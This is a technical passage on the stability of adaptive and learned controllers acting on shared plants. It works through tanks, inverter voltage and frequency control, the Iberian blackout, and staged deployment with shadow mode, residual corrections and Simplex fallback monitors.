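Leakage, also called sigma-modification, continually pulls the gain towards zero or another preset value. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularization in machine learning, which includes pulling a network's weights towards zero. The pull continues even when the gain is right, so leakage can itself cause bursting. Suppose the plant is unstable, dy/dt = y + u, so that it needs a gain above 1, and the controller starts with a gain of 3 and an error of 0.1. Without leakage, the error would vanish and the gain would stay at about 3. With the leakage in the table,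 the gain falls by 1% per second and drops below 1 after 110 seconds. If there is no noise, the error returns to 0.1 after about 280 seconds, when the gain is only 0.18. The error then jumps to about 0.8 before the gain recovers. Smaller bursts follow, and the loop eventually settles at an error of 0.1.

Projection keeps the gain inside a range the designer chose in advance, as the certified projections described earlier do for a network's weights. It works only if that range is reliable, which on a shared plant depends on the other controllers. If two identical adaptive controllers both drift to the cap of 8.5, their total gain is 17, and almost no margin is left.

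Normalization limits how fast a large signal can change the gain, which protects against sudden jumps. In this example it barely delays the drift because the errors are small. It also slows learning when errors are large, such as after a fault. A low adaptation rate has the same drawback, and on its own it only postpones the instability, though it gives operators more time to notice.

The other kind of repair is persistent excitation, which means using a target or probing signal that varies enough to reveal every setting. A sine wave is enough for two gains, because the response has both a size and a lag. The wave must be slow enough for the model to be accurate at its frequency and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues warn that even then, the loop may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. If the signal isn't informative, Åström advises adding a perturbation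 or switching the adaptation off, which he sums up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control tries to have fast adaptation without its dangers. It estimates the combined effect of everything unknown very quickly, then passes the correcting action through a low-pass filter, so that abrupt changes in the estimate don't reach the actuator. Critics argued that little adaptation remains in such a controller. Let σ be the combined unknown effect on the plant

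dy/dt = −ay + u + σ,

where a is now a number the designer chooses. The controller tries to apply u = −σ through a filter with bandwidth ω, so du/dt = ω(−σ − u). If the estimate is perfect, σ equals dy/dt + ay − u. Substituting this makes the terms in u cancel:

du/dt = −ω(dy/dt + ay), so u = −ωy − ωa∫y dt.

This is a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, and it contains no property of the real plant. The critics' conclusion is the title of a 2014 paper, *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*. *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014) reports that, for a zero target and a first-order filter, adaptation does not let the controller stabilize any more plants, and that conventional adaptive controllers can stabilize some plants that no fixed linear controller can.

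Defenders of L1 control reply in *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) that some critics put the filter in the wrong place and so analysed a different controller. They also point out that L1 control, unlike standard designs, bounds the error during transients. They accept that very fast adaptation produces equations that are hard to solve numerically.

Whichever side is right about the name, the algebra is useful because it lets an engineer compute the stability margins of the limiting proportional-integral controller by ordinary linear methods. These margins depend heavily on the filter. On the tank, ω would act as the proportional gain, so it would have to be well below 3.14.

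### Memory or changing weights

Reinforcement learning is closely related to adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues whose title describes it as "direct adaptive optimal control". A policy can adapt in two ways. A recurrent policy with frozen weights adapts through its memory, as the policy that inferred its neighbour's gain did on the one-line plant. An online learner adapts by changing its weights.

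Testing is meaningful when the weights are frozen, because the policy that passed the test is the policy in service. If its memory also fades, a misleading episode stops affecting it after a while. Weights keep whatever an update put into them until another update changes it, much as the gain in the example kept every increase. But memory doesn't always fade. A recurrent network could store a gain in its memory and increase it by y² at each moment, and would then drift just as the adaptive controller did. The engineer therefore has to check that the memory fades. In the recurrent equilibrium networks of Barbara and colleagues, it fades whatever the weights are, so the loop's stability doesn't depend on the reward, the data or the training algorithm.

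That guarantee covers each fixed set of weights, but online learning changes the weights, and switching between stabilizing policies can itself destabilize the loop, as the repeated changes of k did on the undelayed tank. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) derives conditions on the controllers' gains under which a system can update its neural controller any number of times and remain stable. The updates can follow a schedule or wait until the state meets a condition.

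The tank example suggests why waiting helps. Suppose each update can quadruple the stored energy, as raising k from 1 to 4 did in the tank, and the energy halves every two seconds between updates. Updates every second could then build up the energy, but updates more than four seconds apart can't. Saccani and colleagues also show that stability doesn't require each new controller to be optimal, so a controller is still safe to use if its training stops early. They tested the method on nonlinear systems with changing goals and disturbances, where it consistently outperformed a fixed controller.

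*Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (Manna and Naha, 2025) restricts the learning itself by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the policy close to recorded expert behaviour. For linear plants with random disturbances, the paper gives conditions under which every intermediate policy stabilizes the plant, provided that each update uses the exact gradient. An online learner has to estimate its gradients from noisy data, so the exact-gradient requirement is hard to meet. The extra term acts like leakage towards a preset value and probably has a similar drawback. If the retuning of a neighbouring controller makes the expert's behaviour unsuitable, the term still pulls the policy towards that behaviour.

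The guarantees are weaker for a learner that starts with very little knowledge. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) describes a method that explores actively and may try unstable control laws. If the state leaves a predefined safe region, a safe controller takes over. Provided the optimal control law keeps the state bounded, after t steps of learning the state stays bounded on average with probability at least 1 − P₀·exp(−εt), where P₀ and ε are constants. Rohrs and colleagues recommended a similar backup controller in 1985. On a shared plant, the backup has to work with the other controllers as they are at the moment of the switch, when they may be reacting to what the learner has just done.

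### When the neighbours adapt too

The adaptive controllers in these studies each worked alone on a plant. The same mechanisms may also apply when several controllers adapt at once, because an adjustment by one acts on the others like a change in their plants.

On the one-line plant, two controllers that each set their gain to 1 minus the other's kept correcting at the same moment and never settled. Slower updates would help. Suppose n controllers act on the plant, and each one infers the total gain S and moves its own gain by a fraction α of the shortfall, 1 − S. Together they move the total by nα(1 − S), so each update multiplies the distance between the total and 1 by 1 − nα. With α = 0.5, the number of controllers decides the outcome:

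| Controllers adapting | Factor per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | settles |
| 2 | 0 | settles at once |
| 3 | −0.5 | settles |
| 4 | −1 | alternates forever |
| 5 | −1.5 | diverges |

The adaptation also has a loop gain, which adds up across controllers as the pumps' gains did on the tank. With n controllers, the update rate α has to stay below 2/n, so an owner who tests one controller alone can't tell whether its rate is safe. Having the controllers take turns updating would also work here. With α = 0.5, each update would then halve the distance between the total and 1, however many controllers there are, but the owners would have to coordinate.

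Adaptive controllers that share a system can also drive up each other's gains. Suppose two pumps on the tank both use dk/dt = γe², where e is each pump's error, and their sensor readings differ by 1 centimetre. Either pump running alone would bring its reading to target, and its gain would stop rising. When both run with equal gains, they hold the level halfway between the two targets. One pump adds water while the other removes it, and each has a constant error of half a centimetre, as it might if the tank had a leak. Raising both gains doesn't shrink that error, so the gains don't rise more slowly over time as they did in the Rohrs example. With γ = 0.01 and both gains starting at 0.5, their total passes the tank's limit of 3.14 after about seven minutes. The level then oscillates, which increases both errors and makes the gains rise faster. A dead zone as wide as the difference between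 the sensors would prevent this, but neither pump's owner can determine that difference from their own sensor alone.

Exploration adds a further disturbance, because a controller has to probe the plant to learn about it. In 1960, Feldbaum described the conflict between this probing and the caution needed to keep the plant steady, and called it dual control. On a shared plant, the neighbouring controllers also react to the probing. Suppose a learning pump with a gain of 1 varies its flow by 1 centimetre per second at 3 radians per second. If it is the only pump on the tank, the level moves by half a centimetre. If two more pumps with a gain of 1 are running, the level moves by 4.7 centimetres, and an adaptive neighbour would treat that as an error and raise its gain. A slower probe at 0.5 radians per second moves the level by only a third of a centimetre with all three pumps running, but it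 gives little information about frequencies near 3 radians per second, where the loop is closest to instability.

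## Worked case: learned frequency and voltage control in grids with many inverters

Thousands of controllers in a power grid react to shared frequency and voltage, and researchers have trained neural networks to do some of this control. The grid is a useful test of the earlier methods because a learned controller there works alongside many others from different manufacturers.

### Frequency, voltage and droop

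Grid frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation, because the spinning generators make up the difference from their kinetic energy and slow down. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which this stored energy could supply the generators' rated power. If the shortfall is a fraction ΔP of rated power, the frequency starts to fall from its initial value f₀ at a rate of f₀ΔP/(2H). On a 50 Hz grid that loses 10% of its supply, the rate is 0.5 Hz per second with H = 5 s and 2.5 Hz per second with H = 1 s.

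Droop control, the standard response to a frequency error, changes a generator's output in proportion to the error. With a droop of 5%, a 1% drop in frequency raises the output by 20% of the generator's rating. Droop is a proportional controller, like the pump controllers on the tank.

Voltage varies across the grid, and controllers regulate it mainly through reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between source and load without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Voltage droop control sets the reactive power in proportion to the voltage error.

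Solar plants and batteries have no spinning mass, so the grid's inertia falls as they replace conventional generators. Their inverters react faster than a turbine can, and each one responds to a voltage that the others are changing. But inverters are also more flexible, because software can make them follow almost any control law. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) use learning to take advantage of this flexibility. They point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* that linear droop is not optimal for the usual measures of frequency deviation and control effort.

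### Two inverters on one line

Suppose two inverters share a power line. One unit of reactive power from inverter 1 raises its own voltage by 0.2% and the other's by 0.1%. One unit from inverter 2 raises its own voltage by 0.3% and the other's by 0.1%. The sensitivity matrix collects these numbers:

X = [[0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.3]].

At each step, both inverters measure their voltage errors v and set their reactive power to −kv. Without further disturbances, the next errors are −kXv.

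At k = 3, inverter 1 alone multiplies its error by −0.6 at each step and inverter 2 alone by −0.9, so each passes a test on its own. When both run, their behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of X, which are 0.138 and 0.362. The larger eigenvalue gives a factor of −3 × 0.362 = −1.085, so the two voltages swing up and down together, growing by 8.5% per step and doubling about every eight steps. In practice, the inverters would reach their reactive power limits and the swing would continue at a constant size.

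With equal gains, the pair is stable only for k below 1/0.362 = 2.76. Inverter 1 alone would tolerate a gain of 5, and inverter 2 alone a gain of 3.33. If the gains differ, the limit for inverter 1 depends on the setting of inverter 2:

| Gain of inverter 2 | Highest stable gain of inverter 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 5 |
| 1 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 3.33 | 0 |

If the owner of inverter 2 raises its gain from 1 to 2, the neighbour's limit barely falls, but raising it from 2 to 3 halves the limit.

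A low gain corrects little of the error. A joint gain margin of 2 requires k = 1.38, and the inverters then remove only a third of an error that moves both voltages together.

### Small steps and shared measurements

The inverters can use higher gains if they approach their new outputs gradually. In Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, a neural network gives each inverter a target output φ(v), and the inverter moves a fraction ε of the way there at each step:

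q(next) = q + ε(φ(v) − q).

With ε = 1 and φ(v) = −kv, this is the rule of the two inverters above. Yuan and colleagues prove that the grid settles if the targets always respond against the voltage error, taken over all the inverters together, and

ε < 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ and ‖X‖ is the largest eigenvalue of X. For the two inverters at k = 3, this allows steps up to 0.92. The true limit is 0.96, so the theorem gives up little here. At ε = 0.1, it allows gains up to 12, and the inverters then remove 81% of an error that moves both voltages together.

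The condition on φ is looser than in earlier designs, which required each inverter to oppose its own voltage error. Under this condition, an inverter may act to increase its own error as long as the others compensate, which helps if they can exchange measurements. Yuan and colleagues train networks that are convex functions of the voltages and use their negative gradients as the targets, so that the condition holds for any weights. Each group of inverters that can all communicate with one another shares one network.

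The simulation used a model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses (connection points) and 13 solar generators that controlled the voltage. The neural networks learned to imitate the solutions of an optimal power flow calculation, which uses the state of the whole microgrid. They were trained on scaled campus data from 22 days of February 2020 and tested on data from 29 February with 10% random noise. The quantity to minimize combined voltage deviations and power losses.

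| Controller | Cost over the day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No voltage control | 2.376 | – |
| Learned, no communication | 0.772 | 67.5% |
| Learned, small groups communicate | 0.758 | 68.1% |
| Learned, larger groups communicate | 0.721 | 69.6% |
| Learned, all 13 communicate | 0.699 | 70.6% |
| Optimal power flow | 0.456 | 80.8% |

Local measurements alone provided most of the benefit. Full communication closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to the optimum. Yuan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap partly to missing data from buses without controllers and partly to the stability condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. Measurement errors of 1% worsened the objective value by less than half a percent.

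Their proof treats delay, like sensor noise, only as a bounded disturbance, and the theorem guarantees that a small disturbance causes a small deviation. But the error from a delay grows with the swing, so it doesn't stay within a bound fixed in advance. On the two-inverter line with ε = 0.1 and k = 12, the pair stays stable when readings arrive three steps late, but when they arrive four steps late the voltages oscillate with growing swings. Yuan and colleagues leave the inverters' internal dynamics to future work.

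### Inverters that keep retuning themselves

The best gains change as solar output and demand change during the day. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, let each inverter adjust its own gain while it runs, using nothing but its own voltage readings. Each inverter follows q(next) = q − kv, so it keeps changing its output until the voltage error is gone. Between adjustments, the voltage errors follow

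v(next) = (I − XK)v,

where K holds the gains on its diagonal.

Normally an inverter would need the sensitivity matrix and everyone's voltages to work out how its gain affects the whole grid. Dong and Cui prove that it doesn't, because X is symmetric. An inverter can calculate the slope of the grid-wide cost with respect to its own gain by multiplying pairs of its own readings and adding them up. In the shortest version, which looks one step ahead, the slope is

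−2v₀v₁ + λk,

where v₀ and v₁ are two successive voltage errors and λ penalizes large gains. If the errors have the same sign, the grid is correcting slowly, and the inverter raises its gain unless the penalty term is larger. If the sign flips, the grid has overshot, and the inverter lowers its gain.

On the two-inverter line, this rule stays stable up to a gain of 10 for inverter 1 alone, 6.67 for inverter 2 alone, and 5.53 when both use the same gain. Suppose both use a gain of 6 and start with errors of 1%. After one step, the errors are −0.8% and −1.4%. Both inverters detect the overshoot and reduce their gains, although neither has any information that the other exists.

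This avoids a problem the adaptive pumps had, because the inverters' adjustments together form one downhill step on a shared cost function. The penalty on k acts like leakage, so noise can't push the gain up forever. Each gain must stay in a range the designer sets in advance, and for two equal inverters the top of that range must be below 5.53. The proof that every inverter finds the right slope assumes that each one responds only to its present local voltage. If a neighbour has a delay or an internal filter, the symmetry behind the proof is broken and the calculated slope is only approximate. Dong and Cui tested the method in simulation.

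### Frequency controllers that are stable by structure

For frequency control, Cui and colleagues impose the same condition used for the monotone pump controllers: the response must grow with the error and be zero when the error is zero. They build the response from rectified linear units whose combined slope can't be negative, and cap the output at the inverter's power limit.

The condition works because such a controller can only remove energy from the grid's swings. The generators store kinetic energy in their rotation and potential energy in the angles between them. If ωᵢ is the frequency error at bus i, Dᵢ the natural damping there and uᵢ the controller's response, then around a balanced grid the total energy changes at the rate

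−Σ(Dᵢωᵢ² + ωᵢuᵢ(ωᵢ)),

which is never positive. This is the passivity argument that also covered the undelayed pumps. It holds for almost any line parameters and network layout, as long as the angles between connected buses start below 90°. An owner can therefore add another controller of the same kind without a new proof.

Cui and colleagues trained controllers for the New England test system, which has 10 generators and 39 buses, and simulated them with a more detailed generator model than the proof assumes. The loss combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. Across a range of starting conditions, the average loss was about 11% lower than with linear droop with optimized slopes, and about 5% lower than with the same network structure trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the load at one bus, the learned controllers allowed frequency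 deviations similar to droop's but used much less power.

They also trained an ordinary neural network without the condition. Its training loss settled at a finite value, as if training had succeeded, but the grid then oscillated widely in simulation. The researchers explain that training can cover only a finite number of trajectories, and theirs lasted just two seconds each.

The proof assumes that power lines have no resistance, which is a fair approximation for high-voltage transmission but not for local distribution. Many lines in the San Diego microgrid model have a resistance about two thirds as large as their reactance. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (Cui and Zhang, 2021) addresses lines with resistance, for which no one has found a suitable energy function. Cui and Zhang trained a neural network to act as one and penalized the controller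 in training wherever this function did not fall fast enough. The learned function met the conditions at about 99.9% of the sampled states. They use it to guide training and do not offer it as proof of stability.

### What a delay does to the frequency proof

The energy argument sets no upper limit on the slope of a controller, just as the undelayed tank accepted any number of pumps. A delay T between the frequency measurement and the change in power removes this freedom. If the grid behaves as one rotating mass, with no other damping, then frequency accumulates power errors the way the tank accumulates water. The total slope β of all the frequency controllers, in units of rated power per relative change in frequency, must satisfy

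β < πH/T.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the limit on β is 157 for H = 5 and 31 for H = 1. A fleet of batteries with a combined rating equal to the grid's and a droop of 5% has β = 20, which is stable in both cases. With a droop of 2%, β is 50, and the fleet is stable on the high-inertia grid but unstable on the low-inertia one, although it meets the conditions of the proof for monotone controllers on both. Replacing generators with inverters reduces the delay the grid can tolerate, even if the controllers stay the same.

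### Two learned controllers in a microgrid

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes wind turbines that support the frequency by releasing some of the energy in their rotors. An optimizer that knows the disturbance in advance computes the smallest control effort that keeps the frequency above a limit, and a neural network learns to reproduce these actions from local measurements. During training, a matrix inequality like those for single loops ensures that a Lyapunov function exists.

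Kamal and colleagues first tried the same imitation with a linear controller. Without a stability condition, it kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip, but the frequency then began to diverge. Adding the condition made the controller stable, but it could not reproduce the optimizer's actions for disturbances of different sizes, so they used a neural network.

One study simulated a modified 33-node microgrid with two 2-megawatt diesel generators and three 1-megawatt wind turbines. The diesel generators have an inertia constant of only 1 second, so after a sudden shortfall of 0.75 megawatts the frequency starts falling at about 5.6 Hz per second. The frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the neural controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the limit the researchers had set, with it. In another test, a second neural controller ran at the other diesel generator. The two controllers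 did not communicate, and the frequency at both generators stayed above the limit.

This is one of the few tests in which two learned controllers act on the same grid, but the proof does not cover it. The certified model is linear, with four state variables that describe one diesel generator and one turbine, and it omits a deadband that the researchers added to suppress small errors in the neural network's output. The deadband caused a jump in the turbine's power about 15 seconds into the simulation.

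Because the optimizer minimizes control effort, the frequency in every case settles just above the 59.5 Hz limit, and in some runs on the simplified model it dipped slightly below. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to allow for such errors. On a shared grid, the stricter limit would also have to allow for the actions of neighbouring controllers.

### When an inverter interacts with the grid itself

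In the models above, an inverter delivers the requested power instantly. In a real inverter, a phase-locked loop tracks the timing of the grid voltage, and faster control loops regulate the current. When the grid is weak, meaning its impedance is high, the inverter's current noticeably changes the voltage that the phase-locked loop tracks, which creates another feedback loop through the grid.

Sub-synchronous control interaction is a well-known oscillation below the grid's normal frequency. Operators put capacitors in series with long lines so the lines can carry more power, but this also gives the lines a natural resonant frequency. At that frequency, an inverter's controls can act like a negative resistance and feed energy into the oscillation. This kind of interaction damaged wind turbines in southern Texas in 2009, after a fault left them connected through a line with series capacitors.

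Engineers analyse these loops by comparing the impedances of the grid and the inverter at each frequency. The ratio of the two acts as the loop's response, so Nyquist's criterion applies to it. Engineers can measure an inverter's impedance from outside, without access to its software, so this approach suits neighbouring inverters whose manufacturers keep their designs secret.

In *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a stability check to a learned battery controller. The inverter's impedance depends on its voltage and current, so one neural network predicts the impedance at each operating point and another classifies the point as stable or unstable. When the policy selects an unstable point, a search finds a nearby stable one for the inverter to use. In one case, this reduced the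 two components of the current from 18.0 and 8.7 amperes to 13.1 and 6.3.

| Simulated case | Largest frequency deviation |
|---|---|
| No battery | 0.734 Hz |
| Battery, learned policy without correction | 0.402 Hz |
| Battery, learned policy with correction | 0.437 Hz |

The correction slightly reduced the policy's benefit to the grid's frequency. The uncorrected policy did better only because it sent the inverter to operating points where the inverter would oscillate. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on a laboratory inverter connected to a grid simulator. The inverter's currents oscillated and became distorted at the uncorrected points but were steady at the corrected ones.

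The reported 100% stability without violations refers to the region that the classifier had learned. The classifier was 99.64% accurate on the validation points, so it misjudged about one in 280. Errors are most likely near the boundary of the stable region, and the search chooses points close to that boundary. A stricter threshold would leave a larger margin. The classifier also learned the boundary for only one grid impedance. If another inverter connects nearby, the impedance at the battery's connection point changes, and so does the boundary.

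### What the guarantees leave out

Each of these designs has a guarantee that depends on a simplified grid.

| Design | What the guarantee rests on | Main omissions | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | lines without resistance, fixed voltages | delay, inverter dynamics | simulation |
| Cui and Zhang | a learned energy function, checked at sampled states | a proof between the samples | simulation |
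| Yuan and colleagues | a linear voltage model, one update rule for every inverter | delay, inverter dynamics | simulation with campus data |
| Dong and Cui | a linear voltage model, static linear responses | delay, inverter dynamics | simulation |
| Kamal and colleagues | a linear model of one generator and one turbine | the second learned controller, the deadband | simulation |
| Liu and colleagues | a learned map of one inverter's stable points | other inverters, classifier errors | simulation and one laboratory inverter |

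The designs that cover many controllers assume those controllers are simple, while the design that includes an inverter's fast internal loops covers only one inverter. A guarantee for a real grid would have to cover many controllers and the inverters' fast internal loops together. Several of the researchers simulated more detail, which is a partial remedy but shows only that the cases they simulated were stable.

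Neighbouring controllers with proprietary software are a problem for all of these methods. Cui and colleagues' proof holds with unknown neighbours if they all respond in the right direction and without delay. An owner can check the direction with a slow test but needs a faster one to detect the delay. Measured impedances capture both, though a manufacturer's software update can make them outdated.

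None of these six designs has run on a live grid. The San Diego study came closest by using data from a real campus, but it simulated the inverters and the voltages.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The European grid operators' expert panel on the blackout described a cascade in which voltage rose, power plants disconnected, and conventional controls interacted badly.

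In the half hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated twice, once at about 0.6 cycles per second and once at about 0.2. Operators damped the oscillations partly by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. These steps also tended to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

Many wind and solar plants could not counteract the rise because they ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to active power regardless of the voltage. Their gain, as in the two-inverter example, was zero. When such a plant reduces its active power, it also absorbs less reactive power, which raises the voltage further. Plants began to disconnect once the voltage passed the limits of their protection equipment. When a plant that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, the voltage rose for the rest. On the two-inverter line, if inverter 2 disconnects while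 absorbing one unit, the voltage at inverter 1 rises by 0.1%, which may be enough to disconnect inverter 1 too.

In this cascade, fixed settings and protection relays formed a positive feedback loop. The panel did not list learned controllers among the causes. The failure is nearly the opposite of the one in the two-inverter example, where both inverters responded to voltage too strongly. Putting more plants on voltage control would help prevent a repeat, but their gains would add up through the grid, so grid operators would have to set those gains together.

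The two oscillations also show a problem with wide-area damping, in which a controller uses measurements from a distant part of the grid to counteract power swings. The damping it provides is proportional to the cosine of the phase lag caused by the delay. Suppose half a second passes between a measurement and its effect on the grid. At 0.2 cycles per second the lag is 36°, and the controller keeps 81% of its damping. At 0.6 cycles per second the lag is 108° and the cosine is negative, so the controller amplifies the swing. A policy trained only on the slower oscillation could learn a strong response that looks well damped in every test, then amplify the faster oscillation when it appears. The training simulator therefore has to include both oscillations and the full range of delays.

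## Putting a learned controller into service beside existing ones

None of the learned grid controllers has run on a live grid. An operator who wanted to try one would be safer giving it control in steps, keeping a conventional controller ready to take over, and repeating the margin tests whenever the system around it changes.

### From logging to full control

In the first step, which engineers call shadow mode, the policy reads live measurements and calculates actions, but the software only logs them. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, places shadow mode after training in a simulator. The policy then controls a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision before it is given broader control.

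| Step | What the engineer measures | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only | differences from the existing controller's actions, computing time, the policy's slope and lag | an action outside its limits, a late action, or a slope too steep to add to the neighbours' |
| Limited authority | how quickly disturbances die away at each level of authority | an estimated stability limit less than twice the present level |
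| Full authority | gain and delay margins with the neighbours on, off and retuned | a margin below the requirement, or a growing oscillation |

Shadow mode can't reveal an unstable loop directly, because the logged actions never reach the plant. Suppose two pumps with a total gain of 2 regulate the tank, and an engineer runs a policy with a gain of 1.5 in shadow mode. Its commands always oppose the error, so they look sensible. Connecting the policy would raise the total gain to 3.5, above the tank's stability limit of 3.14. The engineer can detect this from the log only by estimating the policy's gain and adding the gains of the other pumps.

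A delay-aware policy also takes its own past commands as input, but in shadow mode those commands never reach the plant. The software has to replace them with the commands the plant received, or the policy's inputs won't match the plant.

In the second step, the software multiplies the policy's action by a fraction that the engineer raises gradually. At each level, the engineer can estimate the stability limit from how quickly disturbances die away, as in the gain test on real equipment. On the tank, with the two existing pumps running, measurements at fractions of zero and one third put the limit at about 0.7. To keep a gain margin of 2, the fraction has to stay below about 0.35. The engineer stops there until someone retrains the policy to respond more gently or an operator lowers the gain of the other pumps.

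Capping the size of the learned controller's actions also limits its authority. If the loop is unstable, a cap only bounds the oscillation, as with the four pumps at full flow, but during the tests this limits the damage if the engineer misjudges the margin.

### A learned correction to a conventional controller

An engineer can also limit the policy's authority by design, keeping the conventional controller and training the policy only to add a correction to its command. Suppose the tank's conventional controller has a gain of 1, and a slope limit keeps the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 times the error. The combined slope is then between 0.5 and 1.5, whatever the network learns. The worst-case gain margin is 3.14/1.5 = 2.09, compared with 3.14 for the conventional controller alone.

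This assumes that the correction depends only on the latest reading. A correction with memory can also respond late. If its L2 gain is at most 0.5, the worst-case gain margin is 1.87.

A neighbouring pump with a gain of 1 reduces the margin further. With that pump running, the conventional controller has a gain margin of 2.14, and the correction can lower this to 1.43. To keep a margin of 2, the engineer would have to limit the correction's slope to 0.07, which would leave the policy with very little effect. The slope limit therefore has to be set from a test with the neighbours running.

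One advantage of the design is that setting the learned correction to zero restores a controller whose margins the engineer already knows. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) uses this property to compare a quadrotor controller with and without its learned part. The correction can also make some things worse. In *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026), a learned policy adjusts the airspeed, altitude and heading targets of a fixed-wing aircraft's autopilot. The autopilot alone held its airspeed better and moved the controls less than it did with the policy.

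Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, trained a network to add an acceleration to the command of a conventional controller for a 0.72-kilogram quadrotor. Like that of Barbara and colleagues, it is a recurrent equilibrium network that reacts to the difference between the measured state and a model's prediction, so it can't destabilize the loop if the model is exact. It also takes the path ahead as an input.

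They compared it in simulation with the conventional controller alone and with model predictive control, on 30 flight paths under each of several altered conditions. The table gives the average position error in metres for the flights that did not crash, with the crash rate in brackets.

| Altered condition | Conventional controller | Model predictive control | Conventional controller with learned correction |
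|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more mass | 0.89 (7%) | 0.78 (10%) | 0.62 (0%) |
| Motors 30% slower | 0.49 (0%) | 0.42 (0%) | 0.44 (0%) |
| 10-newton push | 0.33 (0%) | 0.29 (0%) | 0.22 (0%) |
| 15-newton push | 0.65 (7%) | 0.71 (27%) | 0.34 (3%) |

The 15-newton push is about twice the quadrotor's weight. Pries and Ryll had trained the network with random forces of up to 20 newtons, which partly explains this result. Slower motors add phase lag, so the slower-motor row is the closest to a margin test, and there the learned correction did no better than model predictive control. Model predictive control was also more accurate on two of three paths that demanded more thrust than the motors could give. But it took about 3 milliseconds to calculate each command, compared with 0.6 for the learned controller, so it adds more delay to the loop.

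On a real quadrotor in strong wind, the learned controller followed a racing path more closely than the other two controllers. Its gain and delay margins were not measured. The stability proof holds for the exact model, and extending it to a wrong mass or slower motors would also require a Lipschitz limit on the network.

### Handing over to a fallback

A learned policy can have more freedom if a monitor switches to a trusted fallback controller before the policy causes harm. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, the engineer works out the fallback's region of attraction, and the monitor switches whenever the policy's next action would take the plant out of that region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback keeps control permanently in the traditional version. Their version retrains the neural controller and can return control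 to it.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path, with a simple steering rule as the fallback. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. In the region where it always converged, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. The monitor switches to the fallback 5 centimetres inside that limit, because the robot can travel that far in one control step.

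On a simulated track with sharp corners, a deliberately undertrained policy strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path. With the monitor, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres, which met the 1-metre requirement but exceeded the predicted 0.681 metres because the random paths had not included such sharp turns. The monitored robot averaged 0.50 metres per second, about the same as the fallback alone (0.49) and well below the policy alone (0.81), so the fallback was probably in control for most of the track.

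One reason is that the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds after each switch, the longest it had needed to converge in any relevant simulation. This minimum wait, called a dwell time, is necessary because switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable, as repeatedly changing k did on the tank without its pump delay.

Switching between two controllers without waiting long enough can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable alone. Consider a tank where x is the level error and z is its running total, and both controllers set the flow to −0.5x − kz. The learned controller has k = 4 and the fallback has k = 1. With either one alone, the swings in the level halve about every 2.8 seconds. Now suppose a monitor switches to the fallback just after each peak in the level and returns control to the learned controller when the level reaches its target.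 The swings then grow by 15% every 2.2 seconds, because k rises each time z is largest in magnitude.

The minimum dwell time follows from an energy function for each controller:

V = (x + 0.25z)² + (k − 0.0625)z².

While either controller runs, its V falls in proportion to e^(−0.5t). Switching to the learned controller can raise V by a factor of at most 3.9375/0.9375 = 4.2, and switching to the fallback never raises it. The swings therefore shrink if V falls by more than a factor of 4.2 between one switch to the learned controller and the next, which takes ln(4.2)/0.5 = 2.9 seconds. A monitor can't safely delay a call to the fallback, so the fallback should keep control for the full 2.9 seconds each time.

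A looser rule allows a few quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a time between switches that is safe as a minimum is not safe as an average.

If the learned controller is unstable by itself, V can rise while it has control, and no fixed wait calculated this way is reliable. A fixed wait can also be longer than necessary. For that reason, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed wait with a test of the state. The fallback hands control back once the robot is well inside a small region around the path where the fallback provably converges. The monitor can call the fallback again if the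 policy misbehaves.

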